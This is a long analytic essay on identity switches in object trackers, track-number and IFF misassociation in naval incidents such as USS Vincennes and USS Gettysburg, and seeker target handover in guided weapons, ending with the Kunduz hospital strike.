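The DynUAV benchmark is one of the most demanding recent aerial tests. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, flew a small drone 80 to 120 m above campuses, roads and building sites, by day and night, and made it turn, climb and zoom abruptly. They gave the same detections to 11 trackers. *FC-Track* reports results for crowds seen from closer up, on MOT17, whose videos run at up to 30 frames per second, and on MOT20, which shows denser crowds.

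| Video | Tracker | Switches | Association accuracy | MOTA | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynUAV, aerial | TrackTrack | 256 | 68.9% | 67.0% | Ye and colleagues |
| DynUAV, aerial | StrongSORT | 1,394 | 63.2% | 68.2% | Ye and colleagues |
| DynUAV, aerial | ByteTrack | 3,136 | 53.1% | 63.0% | Ye and colleagues |
| DynUAV, aerial | U2MOT | 6,452 | 53.9% | 55.2% | Ye and colleagues |
| MOT17, streets | TrackTrack | 837 | 66.8% | 81.7% | *FC-Track* |
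| MOT17, streets | ByteTrack | 2,196 | 62.0% | 80.3% | *FC-Track* |
| MOT20, dense crowds | TrackTrack | 719 | 67.4% | 77.5% | *FC-Track* |
| MOT20, dense crowds | ByteTrack | 1,223 | 59.6% | 77.8% | *FC-Track* |

StrongSORT had the highest MOTA of all 11 trackers on DynUAV but made more than five times as many identity switches as TrackTrack. On MOT20, ByteTrack had a slightly higher MOTA than TrackTrack but made 70% more switches. In each comparison, someone choosing by MOTA would have picked the tracker with more identity switches.

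The counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much tracking produced them. Ye and colleagues' error counts and MOTA scores imply that the test video contains about 263,000 marked boxes, so even TrackTrack switched identities about once per 1,030 boxes. At 30 frames per second, that would be one switch for every 34 seconds that an object is in view. In an unknown share of these switches, the object received a new number rather than one transferred from another object.

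UAVDT, an older aerial benchmark, shows vehicles on city streets, highways and at toll stations, filmed at 30 frames per second. Chou and colleagues ran six trackers on its 20 test sequences with the same detector. ByteTrack made 139 identity switches, OC-SORT 153, their own tracker 172, BoT-SORT 382, DeepSORT 416 and SORT 941. MOTA stayed between 20.0% and 21.6% for all six, so a nearly sevenfold difference in switches barely affected it. HOTA ranged from 27.4% to 31.0%, but the paper reports no separate association accuracy.

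Results from different papers are not comparable even on the same videos. *Tracking the Unstable* (2025) reports an IDF1 of 74.7% on UAVDT for its tracker, about twice the 37.9% that Chou and colleagues report for theirs. Much of such a gap can come from differences in detectors and test settings. Chou and colleagues also used the test videos to choose the weights in their matching score, which they acknowledge may inflate their result.

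A tracker that switches identities more often can still spend less time on wrong identities if its errors are shorter. On the MOT17 validation videos, *FC-Track* found 201 switches for ByteTrack and 308 for its own tracker, which looks for mismatches after people overlap and corrects them. ByteTrack's errors lasted 33 frames on average, and half lasted more than ten. FC-Track's errors lasted 18 frames on average, with a median of three. Multiplying counts by average durations gives about 6,600 frames of wrong identity for ByteTrack and 5,600 for FC-Track. Long errors matter more, since a three-frame error would last only a tenth of a second at 30 frames per second. The two trackers had similar numbers of errors longer than ten frames, about 101 for ByteTrack and 91 for FC-Track.

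Better motion prediction removes only some identity switches. *PlugTrack* (2025) blends a Kalman filter's prediction with a learned one, which reduced switches by 5% to 24% for two existing trackers on three datasets. For both trackers, the reduction was smallest on DanceTrack, a dataset of dancers who look alike.

Sun and colleagues report IDF1 for thermal video, rather than switch counts or association accuracy. They raised SORT's IDF1 from 82.3% to 84.9% by joining broken tracks afterwards. This repair needs the later part of the recording, so it could help an analyst reviewing footage but not someone about to fire. When they left out information about how far apart the fragments were, IDF1 fell to 80.5%, lower than with no repair.

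Degraded images add tracking errors. *TriNetra* (2026), which combines colour and thermal cameras for surveillance, blurred or overexposed the middle third of 14 clips and compared each tracker's output with its output on the clean clips. Identical output would give an IDF1 of 1. Three simple trackers scored between 0.69 and 0.75, with association accuracy between 0.71 and 0.73. The clips averaged only 27 frames, and the 95% confidence intervals for IDF1 are more than 0.3 wide, so the test shows that image quality matters but not which tracker works best on degraded images.

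### Crossing, occlusion and camera motion

*Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026) used a laser scanner to track several small drones in four flight scenarios and compared two matching methods. Neither method switched identities while the drones stayed more than 5 m apart, but hard one-to-one assignment made up to 12 switches when they came closer. Joint probabilistic data association, the soft method that averages over pairings, reduced the average from 4.4 switches to 1.6. MOTA was almost the same for both methods, at 0.573 and 0.570.

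Close approaches and long gaps can also lead to different kinds of error. *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* (2026) inspected its own tracker's mistakes and found that it briefly confused people when two of them came within a metre of each other and then separated. Errors with vehicles and robots also followed gaps of more than 29 frames, the limit of the tracker's memory, after which a returning object always gets a new number. These are examples rather than a count, but they suggest that an approval is more likely to move to the wrong object at a crossing, while a long gap more often breaks the track.

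Bridges mostly caused broken tracks in the two videos that Chou and colleagues used, each with three vehicles. Testing six trackers on these vehicles gave 36 cases in which a vehicle could keep its identity number. The trackers changed the number in 15 of them, often because the vehicle reappeared away from its predicted position.

A tracker can cope well with occlusion and still make many identity switches. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) notes that on two MOT17 videos, FastTracker, which has special rules for occlusion, made the most switches of the trackers compared.

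Camera motion is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can turn the correction for it on and off. Ye and colleagues found that correcting for the drone's movement cut identity switches from 439 to 256 for TrackTrack, from 1,123 to 583 for AdapTrack (a tracker with adaptive memory), and only from 6,731 to 6,452 for U2MOT. The gains were largest where the camera moved most. The hardest scenes, including an overpass, combined camera motion with lasting occlusion and small objects, so the three causes often occur together.

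### The chance that a track is still on the same object

A commander who approved a truck ten minutes ago needs to know how likely it is that the track is still on it. Suppose that a track moves to another object 0.02 times per minute on average, or once in 50 minutes. This rate is an assumption for illustration. If the risk is the same at every moment and doesn't depend on what happened before, the chance of no switch within t minutes is

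P(t) = e^(−0.02 × t)

This gives 82% after 10 minutes, 55% after 30 and 30% after an hour. The assumed rate may be optimistic. At 30 frames per second, TrackTrack's count on DynUAV would give a rate nearly 90 times higher, although that count includes new numbers and brief errors.

Real switches occur unevenly over time. *JitTrack* (Shan and Zhang, 2026) shows that switches in drone footage from the VisDrone benchmark often occur during strong camera shake. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* finds that a tracker's internal description of an object changes more abruptly in the frames before a switch. *ARC-SORT* reports that moments when two identities are nearly interchangeable are rare and typically last one frame.

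Because switches cluster, an average rate overstates the risk for some tracks and understates it for others. Suppose half of all tracks are on empty roads and never switch, while the other half are in a city and switch 0.04 times per minute. The average is still 0.02, but after 30 minutes 65% of tracks have not switched (100% on the empty roads and 30% in the city), compared with 55% if every track switched at the average rate. The 29% risk at the single bridge in the earlier example equals the risk from about 17 minutes of tracking at the assumed average rate. A commander would learn more from knowing that the truck had just passed under a bridge beside a lookalike than from knowing how long it had been tracked.

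Benchmark videos are too short to provide the missing figure directly. The longest sequence in UAVDT has 2,035 frames, or 68 seconds. The longest in DynUAV has 2,655 frames, which would be 88 seconds at the same frame rate. A figure for 10 or 30 minutes would have to be extrapolated from about a minute of video.

Benchmarks also contain few examples of the most dangerous error, in which the tracker switches to an object that looks like its target. *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* (2026), which studies SAM 3, a model that outlines a chosen object and follows it through a video, describes this as the hardest failure to detect because the current frame alone does not reveal it. Such switches are rare in ordinary footage, so the researchers added 5,036 constructed lookalike examples to 2,405 natural ones for training. A tracker could therefore score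 well on a benchmark that rarely tests whether it can tell similar objects apart, such as two trucks.

To measure whether a track number stays with the object a person approved, researchers could pick an object at a random moment, note its track number, and check after a set time whether the number is on the same object, on another object, or gone. They should report the last two outcomes separately. Counting only the tracks that never switched is not quite enough, because a track may leave the approved object and return to it before the check.

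Xie and colleagues at Lockheed Martin scored each tracker in two ways. The first method gave credit for any track number on a person, and the second gave credit only for the person's original number. In a video of three people walking, one tracker scored 0.88 by the first method and 0.02 by the second. Their best tracker scored 0.45 on that video and 0.50 on another by the second method. The second method doesn't show whether a lost number disappeared or moved to someone else.

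### From civilian video to military sensors

Test data for military sensors are not public, so most of the open evidence comes from tracking traffic, pedestrians and dancers. A military aircraft may have better optics, a steadier camera and radar that measures distance, which would reduce errors. But it may also watch from much farther away, through smoke or at night, and follow several vehicles of the same model. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) found in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that people can deliberately cause identity switches, so rates from ordinary traffic may be too low where an opponent is involved.

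Tracking performance varies considerably even between civilian tests. All 11 trackers that Ye and colleagues tested scored lower on DynUAV than on MOT17, by 11 to 25 percentage points in MOTA and 8 to 19 points in IDF1. *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries* compared two simulated scenes with the same layout and objects but different visual appearances. Its detector was not retrained for the change, and detection accuracy fell from 49% to 10%. A switch rate measured on city traffic in daylight is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for a thermal camera over a battlefield.

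The test by Xie and colleagues is closer to military use, since they designed their tracker for surveillance missions. But it consists of only two clips, of 124 and 313 frames, with at most three people to follow. In the shorter clip, the tracker mistakenly gives one of the walkers a new number. In the longer one, it gives the right number to only one of the two runners when they return to the picture. Such errors therefore occur in this kind of footage, but two short clips are too few to estimate how often.

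The causes of identity switches probably carry over to other sensors and missions better than the measured rates do. Any tracker that links sightings by position and appearance will have trouble when similar objects come close together or stay hidden for long. How often these conditions arise depends on the mission, and how well the tracker handles them depends on the sensor. An armed force could measure both in exercises by tracking vehicles that carry satellite positioning recorders, which would show which vehicle the track was on at every moment.

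## Track numbers and identity labels shared between sensors

A commander can get a wrong picture when several ships and aircraft pool their tracks, even if every tracker follows its objects correctly. Each ship or aircraft keeps its own records of the same objects, so their software has to decide which records belong together and which track number everyone will use. People and software also label the shared tracks with terms such as "friendly" or "hostile", and sometimes they label the wrong track. Two US Navy cruisers fired on aircraft, one in 1988 and one in 2024, after their crews misread or lost track of this information.

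### When two tracks become one

Suppose two warships report an aircraft at positions 800 m apart. Before merging the reports, the software has to judge whether this gap is normal for a single aircraft. It can use the normalized distance again, this time between two uncertain estimates:

d² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ (P₁ + P₂)⁻¹ (x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the ships' estimates, and P₁ and P₂ are their uncertainties. The formula assumes that the ships' errors are independent. If the standard deviations along the line between the two positions are 300 m and 400 m, the combined standard deviation is √(300² + 400²) = 500 m. The positions are 800 m apart, so the squared distance is (800/500)² = 2.56. This is below the 95% limit of 3.84, so the software treats the reports as coming from one aircraft.

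Two aircraft flying 800 m apart could produce the same reports if each ship had detected only one of them. The software would then merge the reports into a single track, and an approval meant for one aircraft would apply to a track that represents both.

The software can also mistake one aircraft for two. A ship's radar misaligned by one degree places an aircraft 40 nautical miles away about 1.3 km to the side of its true position. If the ships otherwise agree, the squared statistical distance between their tracks is 6.7. This exceeds the limit for merging them, so the software keeps both tracks and the operator sees a second aircraft that does not exist. A higher limit would leave fewer duplicates but merge more tracks of neighbouring aircraft. Comparing speed, heading, altitude and identity codes over several updates helps with both errors, though less when two aircraft fly in formation.

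After ships merge two tracks, they still have to agree on one track number. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes how this worked on Link 11, the data network that American ships used in the 1980s. Each ship had its own block of track numbers and gave one to any new contact it reported. On cruisers with the Aegis combat system, which combines a powerful radar with missile control, software compared the ship's tracks with those arriving over the network. If two tracks matched, the software could adopt the other ship's number and free its own ship's number for reuse.

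This conserved track numbers, but it also meant that an aircraft's number could change on an operator's screen. According to Dotterway, nothing alerted the operator to the change. Aegis also gave each track an internal number that did not change in this way, but operators could not see it.

Link 16, the network that Western forces commonly use today, also carries tracks between units. Each participant broadcasts its own position and identity, so a friendly jet can appear as friendly even if no radar has identified it. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares data at an earlier stage. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, CEC exchanges radar and identity measurements and fuses them into tracks that a ship can use to fire. A ship that receives the measurements can check a doubtful match against them, which is harder if it receives only a finished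 track. But if the fusion assigns a measurement to the wrong aircraft, the error can reach every ship that uses the result.

### How a label gets onto a track

An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft returns a code. The direction of the reply and the time it takes to arrive show where it came from, so software or an operator can match the code to a track. This is also data association, but it matches an identity code to a track instead of a sighting. It can fail in the same way if two aircraft are close together or the system looks for replies in the wrong place.

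Transponder codes differ in how reliably they identify an aircraft. In the 1980s, Mode II was a military code, while both civilian and military aircraft could send Mode III. Mode IV, since succeeded by Mode 5, was encrypted, so a valid reply was strong evidence that an aircraft was friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because transponders break and airliners do not carry the secret military codes.

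A label can also come from a voice report, a rule about where the track began, or an operator's judgment. Once attached, it may stay long after the evidence for it is gone. A code received for one second can leave an aircraft marked as a fighter for several minutes. If the software later splits the track in two, or drops it and starts another, a person or the software has to decide which track keeps the label.

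### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack. The cruiser launched two missiles about seven minutes after first detecting the airliner on radar.

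The best evidence comes from the ship's data recordings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988) combines them with testimony. The recordings show that the airliner climbed continuously and sent only a Mode III code, 6760. They also show how the track numbers changed.

| Time (UTC) | Track number 4474 | Track number 4131 |
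|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Flight 655, as the Vincennes reports it | Not yet in use for this flight |
| 06:48 | Flight 655, until the number changes | Flight 655, as the American frigate Sides reports it |
| 06:51 | A friendly strike aircraft 100 to 120 miles to the southeast, as the British destroyer Manchester reports it | Flight 655, climbing through about 7,000 ft |
| 06:52 | The friendly aircraft, at 11,900 ft and 448 knots | Flight 655, at about 10,000 ft and 360 knots |
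| 06:54 | No longer in the Vincennes's system | Flight 655, at about 13,000 ft when the missiles launch |

The airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131, and about three minutes later its old number reappeared on a friendly jet. At 06:52, someone at one of the cruiser's consoles had the record for 4474 open for five seconds. The screen would have shown the friendly jet's altitude and speed. The ship's tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to other crew members, remembered the change of number, so at least one person in the control room knew of it.

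The investigation also concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred, because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. This is consistent with the reuse of 4474, since the software kept the two aircraft in separate records. However, a person who remembered the old number could still open the wrong record.

#### The military reply credited to the airliner

About three minutes after the airliner took off, the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with code 1100 on a separate IFF display. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code. The supervisor reported a possible F-14 to the control room, and another operator typed the label onto the airliner's track on the large display.

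The investigation traced the error to the way this IFF display worked. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the range gate, the band of distances from which the display accepted replies, stayed over the airfield until someone moved it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground could therefore have sent the reply. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far.

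The investigation found that the operator matched the reply to the wrong aircraft, but the source of the reply is only inferred. The investigators thought that a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14 might have sent it. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, wrote that a military aircraft on the ground was a plausible source but that nobody could verify this. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a later account by the director of the Navy's history command, names an F-14 on the ground as the most likely source.

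The ship's main combat system never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. Its software linked every IFF reply it stored to a track, whereas the separate display could show a reply without linking it to one. The operator mentally linked a Mode II reply to the airliner, and the mistaken F-14 label then spread by voice and on the large display. When the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again, it returned only a Mode III code, but the F-14 label stayed.

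The IFF reading may not have been the only source of the label. Several crew members remembered hearing a report of an F-14 from the ship's signals intelligence room, but the people in that room denied making it. Whatever its origin, the report made it easier to believe that the aircraft was an F-14 when the Mode II code appeared.

Official accounts differ on how much the label mattered. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without it the contact would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would probably have acted the same way. Internal directives of the Joint Task Force Middle East, which commanded American ships in the Gulf, required the ships to treat every track originating in Iran as a presumed enemy, a rule Crist ordered corrected. The aircraft was also approaching the ship and not answering its radio warnings. But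 Fogarty listed the Mode II report among the main grounds for the decision to fire. The false label confirmed a suspicion the rules had already created, so it may have mattered even if it was not decisive.

#### What the reused number may have caused

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, recalled in interviews with Dotterway that he asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 nautical miles away. Neither he nor the operator who answered knew that the airliner's track number had changed to 4131. The operator entered 4474 and got the record of an American A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending at high speed over the Gulf of Oman. This made it seem that the approaching aircraft had begun an attack.

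In Rogers's account, the crews of three ships unintentionally caused confusion over track numbers. The Sides used a number from outside its own block for the airliner. The American destroyer Spruance happened to assign 4474 to the A-6. The Manchester then joined the Vincennes's network with the Spruance's track in its files, which put 4474 back on the Vincennes's screens.

The recordings confirm the change of track number, the second aircraft and the brief look at its record. They do not show that the person at the console was answering the captain, or that the reports of a descending aircraft came from that look. Cox nevertheless presents Rogers's version as fact and says the answer was correct but about the wrong aircraft.

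The speeds crew members remembered are the best evidence for Rogers's version. One recalled the approaching aircraft flying at 450 knots and another recalled 445 knots, the speed the ship reported after the shootdown. The airliner's recorded speed never rose above 385 knots, but the other aircraft was flying at 448 knots. An operator also recalled an altitude of 12,000 ft at a range of 25 nautical miles, when the airliner was at 8,400 ft. The recalled altitude is close to the 11,900 ft recorded for the other aircraft.

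Other evidence fits less well. The investigation found that the altitudes reported to the captain were correct until about 06:53:45, when the airliner was some 15 nautical miles away. The friendly aircraft left the cruiser's system 40 seconds after the five-second look. If the look began in the minute under which the investigators listed it, the track was gone by about 06:53:45 at the latest. In that case, the later false readings could not have come directly from that aircraft's track, though someone could still have repeated what the operator had seen. The investigators warned that they had estimated some of the times.

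Dotterway tested the two-aircraft explanation by comparing 18 altitudes that crew members remembered with the recorded data. Most of the altitudes they remembered from early in the encounter were within 2,000 ft of the airliner's actual altitude, but some from the last minute were 5,000 to 7,000 ft too low. Dotterway takes this as evidence that the crew was looking at two aircraft. The pattern is suggestive, but people tried to reconstruct these numbers after a shocking event, and most of the low ones were well below the only altitude that the investigation's timeline gives for the other aircraft, an A-6. The A-6 could have descended that far, but the timeline does not show whether it did.

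Fogarty's team considered other explanations. Under stress, the tactical information coordinator may have interpreted the screen to fit the expected attack, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. One crew member remembered 7,800 ft, which matched the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. None of these explanations rules out a wrong lookup a minute earlier. The recordings did not capture what the captain and two senior officers did at their own displays, so the investigators could not establish everything those officers looked at.

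The Vincennes crew followed one aircraft throughout, and the missiles hit the aircraft that Rogers meant to hit, so his approval did not transfer to another object. But the crew attached to the airliner a military IFF code from somewhere else and possibly another aircraft's descent, and they misclassified it partly because of this misassociated information. The combat system had the correct altitude and IFF code all along, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if the system had been the only source of information.

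### USS Gettysburg and the missing friendly label

Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other passed just behind a second jet. Houthi forces had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

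In December 2025 the Navy released a redacted investigation report. As quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, it describes frequent IFF faults aboard the USS Gettysburg, including stale replies, missing Mode 5 replies and "IFF not correlating with CEC". With the last fault, the system can receive a friendly reply and have a good track of the aircraft but fail to connect them, so an operator looking at the track sees an unknown object.

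Link 16 could have provided the missing identity, but it was unreliable too. Air Force Times reports that it failed for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the cruiser fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the missing labels. But the investigation found that the link's performance had been declining for weeks, and it also listed a problem with the messages in which aircraft broadcast their own position and identity.

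The cruiser also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on an E-2D early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty. Gaps like these can end a friendly aircraft's track. If the radar then picks the aircraft up again under a new number, its old label does not carry over unless the software or an operator links the two records. The published accounts do not establish whether this happened to either jet.

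#### From unknown to hostile

The equipment faults help explain why the jets appeared as unknown, but the crew themselves judged that they were missiles. A new watch had just taken over in the control room and, according to The Washington Times (2025), did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. The newspaper also reports that the watch should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly. Air Force Times reports that people on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

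It matters a great deal whether a watch team knows that the equipment is faulty. Suppose that one in ten approaching contacts is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. If a working system fails to label a friendly jet only 2% of the time, the chance that an unlabelled contact is a missile is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 85%

If the system misses half of the friendly jets, the figure falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

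With these illustrative rates, the same blank label can support opposite decisions. A crew that believed the IFF system was working would give far too much weight to a missing reply. If the crew also believed every friendly jet had landed, it would have little reason to doubt that an unknown object was hostile, whether or not the equipment worked.

The cruiser's limited experience with the strike group made both beliefs more likely. It had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of supply ships cut a planned ten-day exercise for the group to two days. The cruiser also took no part in planning that night's strikes, and its control-room team did not properly understand when the aircraft would return.

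#### The missing cease-fire order

At 23:25, a legal adviser on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where others had identified an enemy missile. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. So at least one person in the strike group could see the correct identity at about the time the cruiser was firing. But for almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group, gave no order to cancel the engagement or hold fire, according to Air Force Times' report on the investigation.

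An immediate order could not have stopped the first missile. It might have prevented the second launch or allowed the crew to abort that missile in flight, but both launches came within about a minute. The rest of the delay left other aircraft exposed, and the cruiser's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. The War Zone reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so the delay in giving the order was not the only failure. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

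#### Weighing equipment against training

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, but it also lists the IFF and radar malfunctions among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown.

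In the passages that The War Zone quotes, the investigation cites both equipment problems, with IFF, the shared tracking system and Link 16, and inadequate skill among the people on watch. It concludes that the captain's decision was wrong on the information available and that people at several levels could have prevented it. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault was not confined to cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, which suggests that the equipment played a part.

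The faults had also gone largely unaddressed before the shooting. DOT&E reports that the Navy's testers had not operationally tested CEC as integrated on Aegis ships and expected to complete a test in fiscal year 2026. A realistic test might have shown that friendly replies were not reaching shared tracks. People on the cruiser had seen the IFF system fail several times but did not tell everyone who relied on it. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and for not voicing concerns.

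The evidence therefore suggests that a technical failure removed the friendly labels and that the crew wrongly treated their absence as a reason to fire. Better training would not have restored the missing replies, but a well-informed crew could have checked the return plan or called the carrier. If the equipment had worked, the crew would probably not have had to question the jets' identity. None of the published accounts shows which fault left each jet unlabelled, so we cannot tell how much repairing the link between IFF and CEC alone would have helped.

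As in the Vincennes case, the Gettysburg's missiles went after the aircraft the crew had selected. The Vincennes crew had assigned a false military code to an airliner, while the jets the Gettysburg crew selected lacked the friendly label they should have had. More accurate tracking of the selected aircraft would not have prevented either error.

### The 2003 Patriot losses

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Britain's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and that the aircraft's IFF had probably failed. The missing IFF reply contributed to the misclassification. These findings do not show that the system had joined the tracks of two different objects, so the Tornado shootdown is weak evidence of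 a correlation error.

A friendly-fire loss can also become public long before its cause does. When Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed that the fire was mistaken but left the cause to an investigation.

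## Handing the authorized target to a weapon

Many guided weapons have to find the approved target again with their own sensor. The operator's track stays on the drone or ship that made it, so the weapon gets only a position, a picture or a description, and attacks the object that fits best. It can therefore hit the wrong object even if the operator's track was correct until launch. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship made this kind of error while identifying a target by eye, and destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

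### From the operator's track to the weapon

Suppose the drone operator hands the approved truck to a missile crew several kilometres away. The drone's computer works out the truck's coordinates from its own position, the direction of its camera and the distance to the ground. If the camera's direction is off by half a degree, the computed position of a truck 10 km away is off by about 90 m. The coordinates also go out of date as the truck moves. If the truck is travelling at 15 m/s, a missile that flies for two minutes without an update could arrive 1.8 km behind it.

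A bomb guided only by satellite hits whatever is at its coordinates. Weapons meant for moving targets usually carry a seeker, which is a camera, infrared sensor or radar in the nose with software to interpret what it detects. The operator may send the seeker an image patch, a small piece of the drone's picture that shows the truck. The missile then flies to the area, switches on its seeker, compares each object in view with the patch and locks onto the best match.

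When the missile locks on, it starts a new track. Its software has no access to the drone's record of the truck, including the hours of video that linked the truck to the rocket crew. The patch may also show the truck from above, while the seeker views it from the front, which would hide a dent in the roof that distinguished it from its lookalike. The new track can also switch to another object as the missile descends.

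### When the seeker locks on

The safest time to match the weapon's seeker to the authorized target is before launch. A soldier firing a Javelin, an American infrared-guided anti-tank missile, looks at the target through the sight, locks the seeker onto it and then fires, so a person has confirmed that the seeker is on the intended object. The missile then guides itself. It could still switch to another object if the target passes a similar vehicle or drives into smoke, but the short flight leaves little time for this to happen.

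Lock-on after launch allows an attack on a target that is initially too far away for the seeker to detect or is hidden behind a hill. The seeker makes its first match near the end of the flight. Some weapons send the seeker's picture over a link to an operator, who can confirm or reject the match. Without that link, the software alone determines which object corresponds to the one the commander approved.

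Many small attack drones work in a third way. The operator flies the drone by video, marks a vehicle on the screen, and lets the software steer the last few hundred metres. The radio link often fails during this phase because of jamming or because the drone has descended behind trees and buildings. As with the Javelin, a person has seen the target through the weapon's own camera. But if the drone loses sight of the vehicle after the link has failed, it can only follow its programming, which might be to break off, fly on to the predicted position, or search for the vehicle again. A drone that searches again has to re-identify its target without an operator, so it faces the same problem as a missile that locks on after launch.

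### The acquisition basket

The seeker searches an area called the acquisition basket. This area has to be large enough to contain the target despite errors in the coordinates and any movement since launch. A larger basket is also more likely to contain other objects that fit the description.

Suppose there are four similar vehicles per square kilometre, not counting the approved truck, and the seeker searches a circle with a radius of 300 m. The average number of other candidates in the basket is

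4 × π × 0.3² ≈ 1.1

If the vehicles are placed at random, independently of each other and of the target, the chance that there are none is

e^(−1.13) ≈ 32%

So in about two out of three attacks, the seeker would find at least one other vehicle that fits. If it could not tell them apart and picked one at random, it would choose the approved truck 60% of the time, provided the truck was still in the basket.

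| Search radius | Other candidates on average | Chance of none | Right truck if the seeker picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.13 | 88% | 94% |
| 300 m | 1.1 | 32% | 60% |
| 600 m | 4.5 | 1% | 22% |

Doubling the radius quadruples the average number of other candidates. For a 95% chance that the basket contains no other candidates at this density, the radius would have to be about 64 m, a distance a truck at 15 m/s covers in just over four seconds. A seeker can do better than a random pick by favouring objects near the expected position, but only if that position is accurate and recent.

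The assumption of random placement is usually wrong, because vehicles gather on roads, in car parks and in convoys. In open country, the average density may be low, but a truck in a convoy still has lookalikes nearby, so a planner who used the region's average density would greatly underestimate the risk. An operator who can see the truck's surroundings can count the other vehicles instead of using the formula, although the count may change before the missile arrives.

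The result is worse if the truck has left the basket, because the seeker then has no correct match to find. At the density in the example, there is still a 68% chance that another vehicle fits the description. The software could reject any match below a set threshold, but a lookalike would pass.

Users can sometimes set what a weapon does when its seeker rejects every candidate. The Israeli company Rafael added automatic target recognition to its SPICE-250 glide bomb in 2019. According to Rafael, the pilot chooses the type of target and assigns one to each bomb, and the bomb can complete the attack with or without a person confirming the match. If the bomb does not find its primary target, a policy set by the user determines whether it engages a secondary one.

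A bomb that goes on to a second target is still within the authorization if the commander approved both targets. But if the commander approved only the first and someone else left the secondary option on, the bomb attacks an object the commander did not choose, even without a tracking error. A commander would therefore need to know this setting as well as the target before giving approval.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

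On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, killing 42 people. The crew meant to hit an Afghan intelligence headquarters several hundred metres away that Afghan forces believed the Taliban had captured. General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, summarized the military's investigation in November 2015, and US Central Command released the redacted report in April 2016.

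The crew had taken off in a hurry, without a normal briefing or the list of protected sites that showed the hospital. During the flight, an electronic fault stopped the aircraft from sending video and messages. The crew then believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they moved to an orbit about 13 km from the area, which made their targeting sensors less accurate.

When the crew entered the coordinates of the headquarters, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 m from it. They could see that the field was not the target, so they looked for a building that fitted the Afghan forces' description. The hospital was the nearest large building and roughly matched. In the dark, the crew saw nothing that marked it as a hospital.

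The aircraft later returned to its normal orbit, and the same coordinates now pointed to the correct building. The crew kept to the description, although it conflicted with the coordinates and they saw no hostile activity at the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Staff there had access to the list of protected sites but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

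The crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF telephoned at 2:20 to report that the hospital was under attack, but commanders did not recognize the mistake until 2:37, after the firing had stopped. The military later disciplined 16 people.

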